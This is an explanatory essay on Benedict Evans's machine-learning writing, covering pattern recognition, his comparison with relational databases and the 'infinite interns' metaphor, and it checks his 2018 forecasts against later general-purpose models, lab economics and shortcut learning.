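# Benedict Evans on machine learning: the 2018 essays, the database comparison and "infinite interns"

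## Machine learning as pattern recognition: what Evans was explaining in 2018

Benedict Evans is a technology analyst who writes essays and a weekly newsletter about what new technologies mean for companies. In June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, he published *Ways to think about machine learning*, an essay for people who had heard that machine learning was important but could not see what a normal company would do with it. Machine learning software infers its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Evans argued that machine learning finds patterns in data, that it would become part of almost all software, as relational databases had, and that it "gives you infinite interns", meaning a limitless supply of cheap, unskilled attention.

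Evans began as an equity analyst in investment banking, then worked in strategy and business development at Orange, Channel 4 and NBC Universal, according to the Computer History Museum's profile *Benedict Evans*. He worked at Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, from 2014 to 2020, and in 2018 he spent much of his time talking with large companies about their technology needs. He has been independent since 2020, and his newsletter now has 175,000 subscribers, according to his *What matters in tech?*. Andreessen Horowitz made its money from stakes in start-ups, including the grocery delivery company Instacart, the source of the essay's only example with a measured result. Evans's conclusion that machine learning would leave room for many new companies also suited a firm that invests in them. His examples should therefore be checked, although the firm's interest is no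 reason to reject his argument.

### Rules and examples

To write software that tells photos of cats from photos of dogs, programmers used to write rules for finding edges, looking for fur, counting legs and checking whether the ears were pointed. In his April 2019 essay *Notes on AI Bias*, Evans compared this to building a mechanical horse, which is possible in theory but too complex for anyone to specify. A programmer could write thousands of rules and the software still might not work, because cats curl up, hide behind furniture and face away from the camera.

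With machine learning, the programmer supplies labelled photos and the software learns to tell them apart. Evans (2018), in *Does AI make strong tech companies stronger?*, imagined 100,000 pictures labelled "cat" and 100,000 labelled "no cat". The software that learns from them is usually a neural network, a system of many adjustable numerical connections. A photo goes in as a grid of numbers and a guess comes out. During training, a procedure called backpropagation compares each guess with the correct label and adjusts the connections, working backwards from the output, so that the next guess will be a little less wrong. After enough photos, the connections together amount to a rule for recognising cats, though no person wrote it and it is hard to read.

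Researchers had worked on neural networks since the 1950s, with mixed results. Evans (2019) recalled in *The deployment phase of machine learning* that most people in technology in 2012, if they had heard of neural networks at all, would have called them an obscure idea from the 1980s that never really worked. An annual contest, first held in 2010, changed their minds. It used part of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photos. A team under the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li had gathered the photos and paid crowd workers to label them. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million photos in 1,000 categories, then tested them on new photos. Each system could offer five labels per photo, and the judges counted an error only when none of the five was right.

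The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, as the organisers reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto cut it to 15.3% with the neural network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The second-best team managed 26.2%. The 15.3% result used some extra training photos, and with the contest's photos alone the error rate was 16.4%. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) reports that Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer with two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house.

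The contrast between rules and examples slightly oversimplifies this history. The winning systems of 2010 and 2011 also learned from labelled photos, but only in their last step. People had designed the features for the software to measure, such as particular arrangements of edges. The Toronto network learned its features as well.

This made the result interesting to people who had no need to sort photos. Krizhevsky and colleagues later wrote that most computer vision researchers had believed a system needed careful design by someone who understood the task. If a network could sort photos without such a designer, it might also be able to recognise speech or detect credit card fraud without one, given enough labelled data. Google bought the company the three had formed. By 2013 the vast majority of contest entries used the same kind of network, and by 2014 the winning error rate was down to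 6.7%.

A person who has trained for the task gets about 5% wrong. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) was the first published work to beat that figure, at 4.94%, but it cautioned that a better score on one dataset does not mean that machines are better than people at recognising objects in general. The winning error rate fell to 2.25% in 2017, and the organisers then retired the classification contest (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

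### "Hard for people to describe to computers"

Evans came to the subject as an outsider. In *Learning machine learning* (March 2016), he recalled an investor he had met in 2001 who had heard the words "packet" and "mobile" and combined them into a nonsensical forecast about phone companies. Evans worried that he might do the same with AI. He was sure only that AI is "lots of different things, at lots of different stages".

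Three months later, Evans set out the core of his explanation in *AI, Apple and Google*. He wrote that a phone that can find pictures of dogs at the beach is impressive mainly because the software has learned for itself what a dog looks like, from a million pictures with dogs and a million without. He then asked readers to replace the dogs with customers who were about to leave, or with a computer network that had suffered a security breach. An analyst might spend weeks sorting spreadsheets to find the criteria that identify such cases, but machine learning could find those criteria. In April 2017, Evans summed this up in *Ten Year Futures*, writing that machine learning changes "the kind of questions that computers can answer".

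Evans put the idea most exactly in the June 2018 essay, where he wrote that machine learning finds patterns that are "implicit and probabilistic", and that previously only people could find. A recorded customer service call illustrates both terms. The call's date and length are explicit, because the phone system stores them and any program can look them up. The caller's anger is implicit, because it is present in the sound but not recorded in any database field. A machine-learning system can compare the recording with calls that people have labelled as angry and estimate the probability that this caller is angry, though the estimate will sometimes mislead.

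Evans thought it more useful to call such problems "hard for people to describe to computers" than to use the common description, hard for computers and easy for people. Almost anyone can hear that a caller is angry, but few people could write down a test for anger that a programmer could use. Such problems become tractable when examples can replace the description. In *ChatGPT and the Imagenet moment*, Evans (2022) described this as turning logic problems into statistics problems.

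Such a system can also learn the wrong thing, because it has only the examples to go on and will use whatever separates one set from the other. In his 2019 essay on bias, Evans described image recognition systems that label a photo of an empty grassy hill as "sheep", because most photos of sheep show much more grass than sheep. He also cited a project to detect skin cancer in photos, where the software had sometimes learned to detect rulers because dermatologists often put one next to a cancer to show its size.

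### Four phrases to avoid

Evans thought that much of the public discussion obscured this explanation. In June 2018 he listed some unhelpful ways of talking: "Data is the new oil"; the idea that Google and China, or some other giant, "have all the data"; "AI will take all the jobs"; and the term "AI" itself.

Evans objected to both phrases about data because data is not interchangeable. A refinery can use oil from many different fields, but more handwriting samples will improve a system that reads handwriting and do nothing for one that predicts gas turbine failures. No company can therefore have "all the data" in a sense that matters. Google will have "all of the Google data", as he put it that December, while General Electric has the turbine data and American Express has the card fraud data. He saw some truth in the fear that data would strengthen already strong companies, but only "in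 fairly narrow ways".

He had less to offer on jobs. He argued that automation takes over one task at a time, and that Excel "didn't give us artificial accountants". That doesn't settle how many accountants a company will employ once software does part of their work, and Evans gave no employment figures.

Evans objected to "AI" because the term tends to end a conversation as soon as someone uses it. "You can't analyze 'AI'," he wrote. Two years earlier he had called it an "impossibly broad term". The term also encourages people to imagine one general intelligence on its way to becoming HAL 9000, the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Evans saw only separate tools, each closer to a washing machine than to a mind. He proposed that people talk instead about automation, relational databases, and enabling layers, meaning technologies that become components of many companies'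 products.

### Three kinds of use

Managers who accepted all of this could still not know what to use machine learning for. A team at a large American media company told Evans they knew machine learning could index ten years of video of their presenters interviewing athletes, "but what do we look for?" To help, he sorted the possible uses by the type of data and the type of question.

One use of machine learning is to get better answers to a question a company already asks about data it already has. Evans's example was Instacart, which pays people to collect customers' groceries from ordinary shops and wants them to finish quickly. In the interview *5 Q’s for Jeremy Stanley, Vice President of Data Science at Instacart* (New, 2017), Stanley explained that the obvious solution, computing the shortest route around the shop, works poorly. Shops have obstructions, people move through them in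 certain directions, and shoppers like to pick up produce first and frozen food last. Stanley's team instead trained a neural network on the order in which its shoppers had picked items. Given the items still on a list, the network predicts which one the best shopper in that shop would take next. The app then shows the list in the predicted order.

Evans reported that this "delivered a 50% improvement" and that just three engineers had built it, using free tools from Google. He did not specify what had improved. Springer (2017), in *Can artificial intelligence solve e-commerce inefficiency?*, reported that shoppers with the predicted order were twice as fast as those following the computed route, which would fit Evans's figure, although Instacart kept the actual times confidential. A post by the events company RE•WORK put the saving much lower, at upwards of 10% of picking time in some cases,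 so how much time the system saved remains uncertain. Instacart made it the default for all its shoppers in 2017.

The second kind of use is to ask new questions of data that a company already holds. In the discovery stage of a lawsuit, for example, each side must hand over relevant documents, and the other side may receive a million emails. Lawyers could already search these for keywords. With machine learning they can search for emails that are angry or anxious, whether or not the writer used either word, or for a cluster of messages that looks out of place. Evans named no company when he gave this example in June, but when he repeated it in December he named Everlaw, another company in his employer's portfolio. He added that software can learn what anxiety looks like from emails unrelated to the case, so the vendor does not need the client's documents to train it.

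Evans was most excited by the third kind, in which computers can analyse new types of data. They could already store photos, recordings and videos, but could do little with the contents. His example was a company supplying seats to car makers, which had connected a cheap smartphone image sensor to a cheap chip running a neural network to check the fabric for wrinkles. Previously, as he put it, "A person had to look." The device can be cheap because a developer trains the network on a vast set of images in a data centre, and the finished network can then run on hardware that might sell for $10 or $20, as Evans (2016) had explained in *Cameras, ecommerce and machine learning*. In 2019 he described a similar camera that one of the big outsourcing consultancies had built for another manufacturer's production line. He identified neither manufacturer and gave no error rates, so these cases illustrate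 what was possible but not how well it worked.

### Systems that write, and systems with many uses

In most of these examples, data goes in and a label comes out: angry or calm, wrinkled or smooth. At the time, Evans did not discuss software that writes. In December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, he explained that generative systems "run this in reverse". Once a system has identified a pattern, it can produce something new that seems to fit it, which he called pattern generation. The Instacart system had already done something similar by predicting one item after another to produce a sequence, and Stanley had told Springer that the method was very similar to one for translating sentences.

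The other omission was a single system with many uses. "Each thing you build can only do one thing," Evans wrote in December 2018, giving the example of a translation system that cannot recognise cats. He added that this was "a moving target", because researchers were trying to make learning carry over from one task to another. A single large language model, which is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, can now translate, answer questions, draft a contract and produce code, and many such models can also recognise a cat in a photo. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little supervision. In 2018 Evans expected detecting angry calls, anxious emails and wrinkled fabric to require different software and data for each, and often a different company, but a business can now use the same model for all three.

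## The comparison with relational databases, from 2018 to 2026

In June 2018 Evans suggested relational databases as a guide to where machine learning would lead. Databases were exciting around 1980, and hardly anyone outside an IT department now thinks about them. He predicted from this comparison that machine learning would end up inside nearly every product and that no single company would own it. As part of the same comparison, he expected each problem to need its own software, and often its own company.

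### A question nobody had planned for

A relational database keeps data in tables and links the tables through values they share. A shop might have one table of customers and another of purchases:

| Customer number | Name | City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ahmed | Leeds |
| 2 | Brown | York |
| 3 | Clarke | Leeds |

| Customer number | Product |
|---|---|
| 1 | Kettle |
| 2 | Kettle |
| 3 | Toaster |

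Evans gave the example of asking for "all customers who bought this product and live in this city". If the product is a kettle and the city is Leeds, neither table alone holds the answer. The database joins the rows that have the same customer number, which gives three longer rows, each with a name, a city and a product. It then keeps only the rows that contain both "Kettle" and "Leeds", which leaves Ahmed. The user describes the result in a short request in SQL, the standard language for relational databases, and the software works out how to find it.

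In many older databases, a programmer had to decide in advance how to link records. If a shop had filed each purchase under its customer, listing one customer's purchases was easy. Finding everyone in Leeds who had bought a kettle could mean writing a new program to read through the whole file. Evans wrote that such a question generally needed "a custom engineering project". Once such questions became routine, companies could use their records to study the business as well as to keep track of it.

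Machine learning did something similar for implicit information, such as the anger in a caller's voice, but it gives an estimate, while a correct query on accurate tables gives an exact answer.

### From Oracle to Starbucks

In Evans's account, relational databases gave us Oracle, which sold them, and SAP, a German company whose software handles other companies' accounts, stock and orders. SAP and its competitors "gave us global just-in-time supply chains", in which goods arrive shortly before a company needs them instead of waiting in a warehouse. Those supply chains gave us Apple and Starbucks.

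The dates don't fit this chain. Edgar Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed the relational model in 1970, and Oracle sold its first relational database in 1979. Five former IBM employees had founded SAP seven years earlier, in 1972. SAP's R/3 software, which ran on relational databases, came out in 1992. Toyota had worked out just-in-time production by the 1970s, using paper cards. Starbucks opened in 1971 and Apple in 1976. Relational databases helped these companies and methods reach global scale, but did not create them.

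The weaker claim is enough for Evans, who wanted to show that much of the benefit of databases went to companies that used them and did not sell them. He wrote that nobody dismissed Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, on the grounds that "Oracle has all the database". Salesforce built its service on Oracle's database. But a technology can become part of everything and still make its main supplier rich and powerful, as Oracle's history shows. Oracle became one of the world's largest software companies, and in 2005 it bought PeopleSoft, one of Evans's own examples of a company built on relational databases.

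### Why no company would win

The first part of the argument is that every company has a reason to adopt a technology that makes useful questions easy to ask, and once they all have, it gives none of them an advantage. In December 2018 Evans wrote that Wal-Mart owed part of its success to managing its stock with databases, but that a new retailer announcing "we're going to use databases" would interest nobody. He wrote that SQL "became part of everything and then disappeared", and that machine learning would do the same.

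But wide adoption does not guarantee many suppliers. Web search is used everywhere, and Google supplies most of it. Evans therefore also had to argue that machine learning has only limited network effects, meaning a product does not become much more valuable to each user as more people use it. He pointed out that the database used by Safeway, a supermarket chain, does not improve when Caterpillar, a construction machinery maker, buys the same one.

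Machine learning looked different from databases because it learns from data that customers supply. Evans described the circle that people feared, in which more data makes a more accurate model, which makes a better product, which attracts more users, who bring more data. He replied that "Data isn't fungible", so the circle can operate within one use, but winning there gives a company no advantage in another.

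The December essay was more careful than that slogan. Some data belongs to one business. General Electric's engine readings might or might not help to analyse Rolls-Royce engines, but General Electric will not share them. Other data is useful to many companies, and here Evans accepted that "there are network effects". A vendor that learns from the calls of a hundred call centres may well beat a newcomer at detecting angry customers. In other cases, more data soon stops helping. A manufacturer of very large vehicles had used machine learning to detect flat tyres more accurately, and the examples were not hard to collect. "This is a feature, not a moat," Evans wrote, using "moat" to mean lasting protection against competitors. His argument therefore implies that one company could dominate call analysis, but not machine learning as a whole.

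In October 2019, Evans described how machine learning was spreading. The first start-ups had sold basic abilities such as speech recognition, and large cloud companies had absorbed most of that business. Established software companies were adding machine learning to their products, often invisibly. New companies were using it to solve narrow problems. Descript, for example, lets radio producers edit a recording by editing its transcript. Manufacturers were having systems built for their own production lines. Evans wrote that a big company has "dozens or hundreds of databases from dozens of different suppliers". He thought machine learning would look much the same, and summed this up as "ML is the new SQL".

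Even in this account, a few companies supplied the shared parts. Descript could rent speech recognition from Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of building it. Evans was confident that Amazon's cloud business would never build Descript, but Descript still had to buy from a supplier like Amazon.

### Washing machines

The case against a single winner also depended on machine learning remaining a collection of separate tools. If one system could do most of the work, its owner would have a power that Oracle never had. Evans wrote that people in the 1950s imagined humanoid robots doing the housework, but "We didn't get robot servants - we got washing machines." A washing machine does not know what water or clothes are, and it cannot wash dishes. He expected each application of machine learning to be just as narrow.

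This premise began to fail two years later. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the change to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It was the first model that could do a wide range of tasks, from translating to answering trivia questions, without separate training for each. In July 2023 Google extended the approach to robots with RT-2, taking a model that could already handle text and images and training it to produce a robot's movements directly.

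General models now come close to the robot servant, Evans's example of a mistaken forecast. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which leading language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It made no mistakes when playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting parts to a cart on a conveyor.

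The models did badly at housework. They put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Even so, Evans's claim that each system can do only one thing is now in doubt.

Specialised systems may still be better at physical work. In October 2026, the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported on RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tests. Four general models did better than specialised robot-control systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised system called Paimon at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. But a month later, after the release of stronger general models, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked language models first and second in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every specialised one. Playground also found that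 the smartest systems cost the most, so a factory that only wants to check car seats for wrinkles may prefer a cheap camera built only for that.

Evans's point about data has lasted better than his point about systems. A general model can often read a customer's handwriting without any samples from that customer, because it has already learned from other material. But readings that General Electric keeps to itself cannot improve anyone else's model. General Electric once had to train a separate system to analyse those readings, and can now give them to a general model or have the model write software to analyse them. Private data still protects the company that owns it, but it no longer means that each use needs a different supplier of machine learning.

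### "Excel is 'general purpose' too"

In July 2023, Evans conceded part of this in *AI and the automation of work*, writing that a large language model "looks like a much more general purpose technology". He also saw that this might affect his forecast, because large companies were each using almost 500 separate applications and ChatGPT might collapse many of them into "one prompt box".

He thought this unlikely, because "Excel is 'general purpose' too, and so is SQL", and there are still many kinds of database. A law firm partner who wants a first draft and an insurance salesperson challenging a claim need different controls and tools around the model. Evans thought they would probably need different training data too, which looks less likely now that one model can do both jobs. He expected start-ups to take more tasks from Word, Salesforce and SAP, much as earlier start-ups had built companies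 around tasks people used to do in a spreadsheet.

With this reply, Evans changed the comparison. In 2018, he had likened machine learning to databases because each application was separate and learned from its own data, but in 2023 his point was that a general tool is not yet a product. Excel, however, unlike a language model, cannot write the application that would replace it. If a model can build a tool in five minutes, or do the task itself, a company may have no reason to buy the tool.

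Evans addressed this objection in *AI, tools and transformation* in September 2026. He argued that the main difficulty had always been noticing that a task needs a tool and then working out what the tool should do, rather than writing the code. A very good divorce lawyer thinks about cases and clients, not about the ideal legal software. Even someone with a better way to handle invoices cannot impose it on 500 people in five departments.

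Evans placed a company's software on a range from "improvised" to "institutionalised". A small firm that hires five or ten graduates a year can track them with email and a shared spreadsheet. The accounting firm PwC hires 3,000 to 4,000, so it needs dedicated software that everyone uses in the same way. As a task becomes more frequent and more important, companies want security, maintenance and a record of who did what, and eventually pay a supplier for them. He described Carta as a $4 billion company that "manages one spreadsheet for your CFO".

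In this account, a chatbot is another place to improvise, like Excel and email. Some tasks move to it from existing applications, and others move from it to new ones. Evans says AI "moves the thresholds", so the small firm might keep its spreadsheet longer before buying anything. The account convincingly explains why companies own so much software, especially for work that many people share, but it includes no estimate of how far the thresholds will move. If they move far enough, many of those hundreds of applications will lose their customers.

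### Models as infrastructure

If applications survive, most of the profit might go to the companies that make them, or to the few that make the underlying models. In *AI eats the world*, a slide presentation from May, Evans (2026) set out a "provisional thesis" that favours the applications. He argued that chat is a poor way to use software, so most people will need applications, and the labs that build the models cannot make them all. He also argued that models are commodities, meaning that buyers can swap one for another, and that they have no network effects. They will therefore become infrastructure, while innovation moves to the products built on them.

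Evans here compared models with mobile networks. Phone companies spent heavily to carry a vast increase in data, and the industry is worth a trillion dollars, but other companies built the services people wanted and made the money from them. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon's cloud business planned to spend about $700 billion on data centres and other assets in 2026. Evans asked what they would get for it if models turned out to be a low-margin business. He thought the labs could charge high prices for now because demand was far ahead of supply, but that "long-term pricing power is unlikely".

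In 2018 Evans argued that no company could win everything because every application was different, whereas he now argues that no lab can win because the models are so alike. The newer argument depends on the labs' models staying similar, and Evans limited it to "most general and consumer use".

Within that limit, the evidence for it is good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that for most purposes Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, reported that OpenAI had cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80%, and that the strongest models' share of all the text that models process had fallen from 53% in August to the mid-40s. Tunguz is a venture capitalist, as Evans was in 2018, and cheap models help start-ups that build on them. Patience (2026),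 in *Patience on AI*, argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, hold prices down even when few customers switch to them. Meta had just released one that runs on two desktop computers.

The choice of model still matters for difficult work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chip design, law, finance and other specialised fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The paper also notes that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. A buyer with a hard problem may therefore pay a great deal for the right model, but most buyers have no reason to.

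Anthropic's accounts fit both views. In *Anthropic's IPO*, Lorica (2026) reported from the company's stock market filing that each dollar it spent on computing brought in about 40 cents of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 in the quarter to June 2026. After paying to train new models, it made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, an 8% margin. That is low for a monopolist, and Evans would attribute it to the shortage of supply. In *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) found that more than 80% of the company's revenue came from models no more than six months old. Customers will evidently pay for the newest model but soon lose interest in older ones.

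*The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026), a post on a personal blog, argues against the commodity view by distinguishing a single model from a lab. It accepts that a single model is a commodity, because any given level of ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year. But it argues that a lab is not a commodity, because a lab can keep releasing better models, and that the question is "who stays ahead". This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats today's models as the labs' final product. However, it assumes that some lab will stay ahead, and so far it has been hard to tell which of the leading labs is ahead.

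In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. Hong (2026) tried both models on Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the group's standard for an employee. The previous generation's overall scores were also close, at 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed that OpenAI's model was ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's in software.

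A leading lab could extend its lead if its models speed up the research that produces the next model. Like a network effect, this could leave a single winner, but it does not depend on how many customers a lab has. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks looking for such a speed-up at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had to leave out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. METR's estimate of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to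 1.4 times when it included other labs' models.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's central plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. But if OpenAI and Google gain as much from their own models, all three will advance together and buyers will still be able to choose between them. Evans's thesis would be in doubt if one lab gained much more than the others and kept its best models for its own research. Epoch's index might not show this, because a lab can have a stronger model than any it sells.

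## Infinite interns: what the 2018 metaphor says and where it stops

In the June 2018 essay, Evans suggested that managers imagine a new kind of staff, unlimited in number but not very skilled. He meant this to help where the database comparison didn't, as with the media company that had ten years of video interviews but no idea what to look for in them.

### Dogs, seconds and ten-year-olds

One of Evans's colleagues had suggested that machine learning would be able to do anything you could train a dog to do. The comparison suited tasks like checking car seats for wrinkles, which Evans thought took no experience, just "a mammal brain". But he thought it overrated the software, because dogs have general intelligence and common sense, and no neural network of the time had either.

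Evans took another rule from Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's main neural network team and then run AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Evans's version, machine learning will be able to do anything you could do in less than one second. Ng (2016) was more careful in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, writing that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can "probably" automate it now or in the near future. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts. He added that such tasks are often part of a larger process, which a company also has to understand.

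Evans preferred to say that machine learning gives you "infinite interns, or, perhaps, infinite ten year olds". He did not explain why, but the intern metaphor also covers how much work a company can have done, while the trained-dog comparison and the one-second rule describe only how hard a task can be.

Evans used a pile of photos to show how skilled these workers were. Five years earlier, a computer could do little more than sort them by size. A ten-year-old can separate the men from the women, a fifteen-year-old can judge who looks cool, and an intern can pick out the photo that is "really interesting". Evans thought the software of 2018 matched the ten-year-old and possibly the fifteen-year-old, but that it "might never get to the intern".

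Evans doubted that machine learning would ever match an intern, and in the next sentence he asked what readers would do with "a million fifteen year olds". The phrase "infinite interns", which he later reused for generative AI, therefore meant less in 2018 than it seems to. His doubt was reasonable for systems that learned one task from labelled examples. People can label photos as cool or uncool, even if they disagree about some, but whether a photo is interesting depends on who is asking and what they already know, which a fixed set of labels can't capture.

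### A million phone calls

The metaphor is about how much material a company can inspect. Any call centre employs people who can hear that a customer is angry, but it can't afford to have them listen to every call. Evans therefore asked which calls, images, file transfers and credit card payments a company would inspect if it had a million teenagers to do it. "We're not automating experts," he wrote. His examples were instructions such as "listen to all the phone calls and find the angry ones" and "Read all the emails and find the anxious ones", in which the important word is "all". His three kinds of use sorted tasks by data and question, whereas the metaphor draws attention to work that nobody does because it would cost too much.

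An illustration with invented numbers shows what the extra attention is worth. Suppose that a company records a million calls of six minutes each. Listening to them would take 100,000 hours, or 50 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Suppose also that 1% of the callers are angry, and that a machine-learning system catches 90% of the angry calls but wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
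|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Not angry | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged calls are angry. The system is right about 95% of the calm calls, but there are 99 calm calls for every angry one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. People still have to check the results, but they have only 58,500 calls to hear, which takes about three working years instead of 50. They would have to listen to about 900,000 randomly chosen calls to find the same 9,000 angry ones.

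The harm from false alarms depends on what the company does with them. A supervisor who listens to a calm call by mistake loses six minutes. If a bank used a system with the same error rates on card payments and blocked every payment it flagged, it would reject 49,500 honest purchases in every million.

The metaphor also leaves out the need for training data. A manager can ask an intern to find angry customers without first supplying thousands of examples, but the systems of the time needed them. According to Ng, a system that tagged photos containing people needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and speech recognition needed tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio. Machine learning was therefore worth using when a company, or a supplier with many customers, had to answer the same question a vast number of times, but a business with a few hundred calls would have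 done better to have someone listen to them.

### One very fast intern

Evans himself said the metaphor stops applying in some fields, where machine learning can find patterns that no ten-year-old, "or 50 year old", would recognise. He compared this to one extremely fast intern who looks through ten million images and reports that a pattern started to appear in the third million. His example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

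Evans wrote that AlphaGo "was given the rules and a board" and left to work out strategies by playing against itself. This is wrong about the program that beat Lee, which began by learning from people. In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) explained that DeepMind first trained a neural network on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it could predict the expert's next move 57% of the time. The network then played thousands of games against other versions of itself and improved through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that favours moves that lead to wins. DeepMind used these games to train another network to estimate who would win from a given position.

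Evans was right that AlphaGo did not play as chess computers had, but it still searched through possible moves. One neural network narrowed the search to promising moves, and another judged positions so that the program did not have to play every line to the end. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had searched thousands of times more positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that the networks could match the best earlier Go programs without any search.

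Evans's description does fit AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, eight months before his essay. It used no human games, as his colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz explained on the firm's podcast. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that it started with random moves. A neural network guided the search for good moves, and DeepMind trained the network on the resulting games to predict both the moves and the winner. The better network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The correction helps Evans, because a program that had never seen a human game is better evidence that machines can find what people have missed.

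He did not expect this everywhere. The field has to be narrow enough that people can give the software the rules or a score, but deep enough that examining all the data might turn up something new. Go meets both conditions. Every game ends with a winner, so the program can play millions of games and learn from each result without a person to judge it. A phone call has no such result. If people decide which training calls count as angry, the software learns to reproduce their judgments and has no independent way to detect their mistakes.

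A company can sometimes get a score by changing the question, for example by asking whether the caller cancelled their account within a month. The software might then find warning signs that no supervisor had noticed. But while a Go program can try different moves repeatedly, the software could not replay the call with a different answer from the agent to see whether the customer would have stayed.

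Evans's condition has proved a good guide. Mathematics satisfies it unusually well, because the rules are exact and software can check a formal proof. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, included solving long-standing mathematical problems in her list of AI's successes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). AlphaGo is hard to reconcile with the rest of the metaphor, however. It could beat a world champion at Go but could not sort a single photo, so machines do not acquire abilities in the same order as children.

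### What the dog learned

In April 2019, in *Notes on AI Bias*, Evans used the dog again, this time as a warning. With a trained dog, he wrote, "you're never totally sure what you trained the dog to do". The same essay described the systems that detected grass instead of sheep and rulers instead of skin cancer. It also gave a hypothetical case in which a manufacturer collects readings from 1,000 gas turbines that were about to fail and 1,000 that were working well. Of the failing turbines, 75% have a Siemens sensor, compared with only 12% of the good ones, although the sensor has nothing to do with the failures. Software trained on these readings would learn to spot Siemens sensors. A rule that used only the make of the sensor would classify 81.5% of the turbines correctly, so the software would look fairly competent.

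An engineer who thought of it could check the sensors, but some differences are invisible. Evans imagined a clinic that photographs healthy skin, updates the software on its phones, and then photographs diseased skin. A slight change in how the phones clean up images could then distinguish the two sets, without anyone who looked at the photos noticing. Deleting the information that causes the problem may not help either. Amazon built a system to screen job applicants using the résumés of past successful hires, most of whom were men. It reportedly favoured men even when a résumé did not give the applicant's sex, and Evans suggested it might have picked up on word choice or school sports. Amazon noticed the problem and never put the system into use.

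Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. In one example, a system detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, then did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal marker in the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

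Developers normally test a finished system on data they set aside at random, but this does not catch the problem because the set-aside X-rays contain the same markers as the rest. To find a shortcut, they have to test the system on data that differs systematically, such as scans from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Geirhos and colleagues also warned that a larger dataset does not remove the problem, because it usually contains shortcuts too.

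Researchers have found the same behaviour in animals, which supports Evans's choice of a dog. Rats that appeared to find their way through a maze by telling apart slightly different colours, despite their poor colour vision, were in fact smelling the paint.

The intern is a more misleading image, because managers have a lifetime of experience with the mistakes people make. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argued that human errors cluster around subjects a person does not know well, get worse with tiredness, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Many of our checks depend on these patterns. Casinos, for example, rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Schneier and Sanders wrote that the errors of large language models are scattered across subjects and are stated as confidently as correct answers.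 Mitchell similarly argued that a person who is good at one task will usually be good at similar ones, but that this does not hold for AI. She thought picturing AI as an individual mind encourages people to expect that it will.

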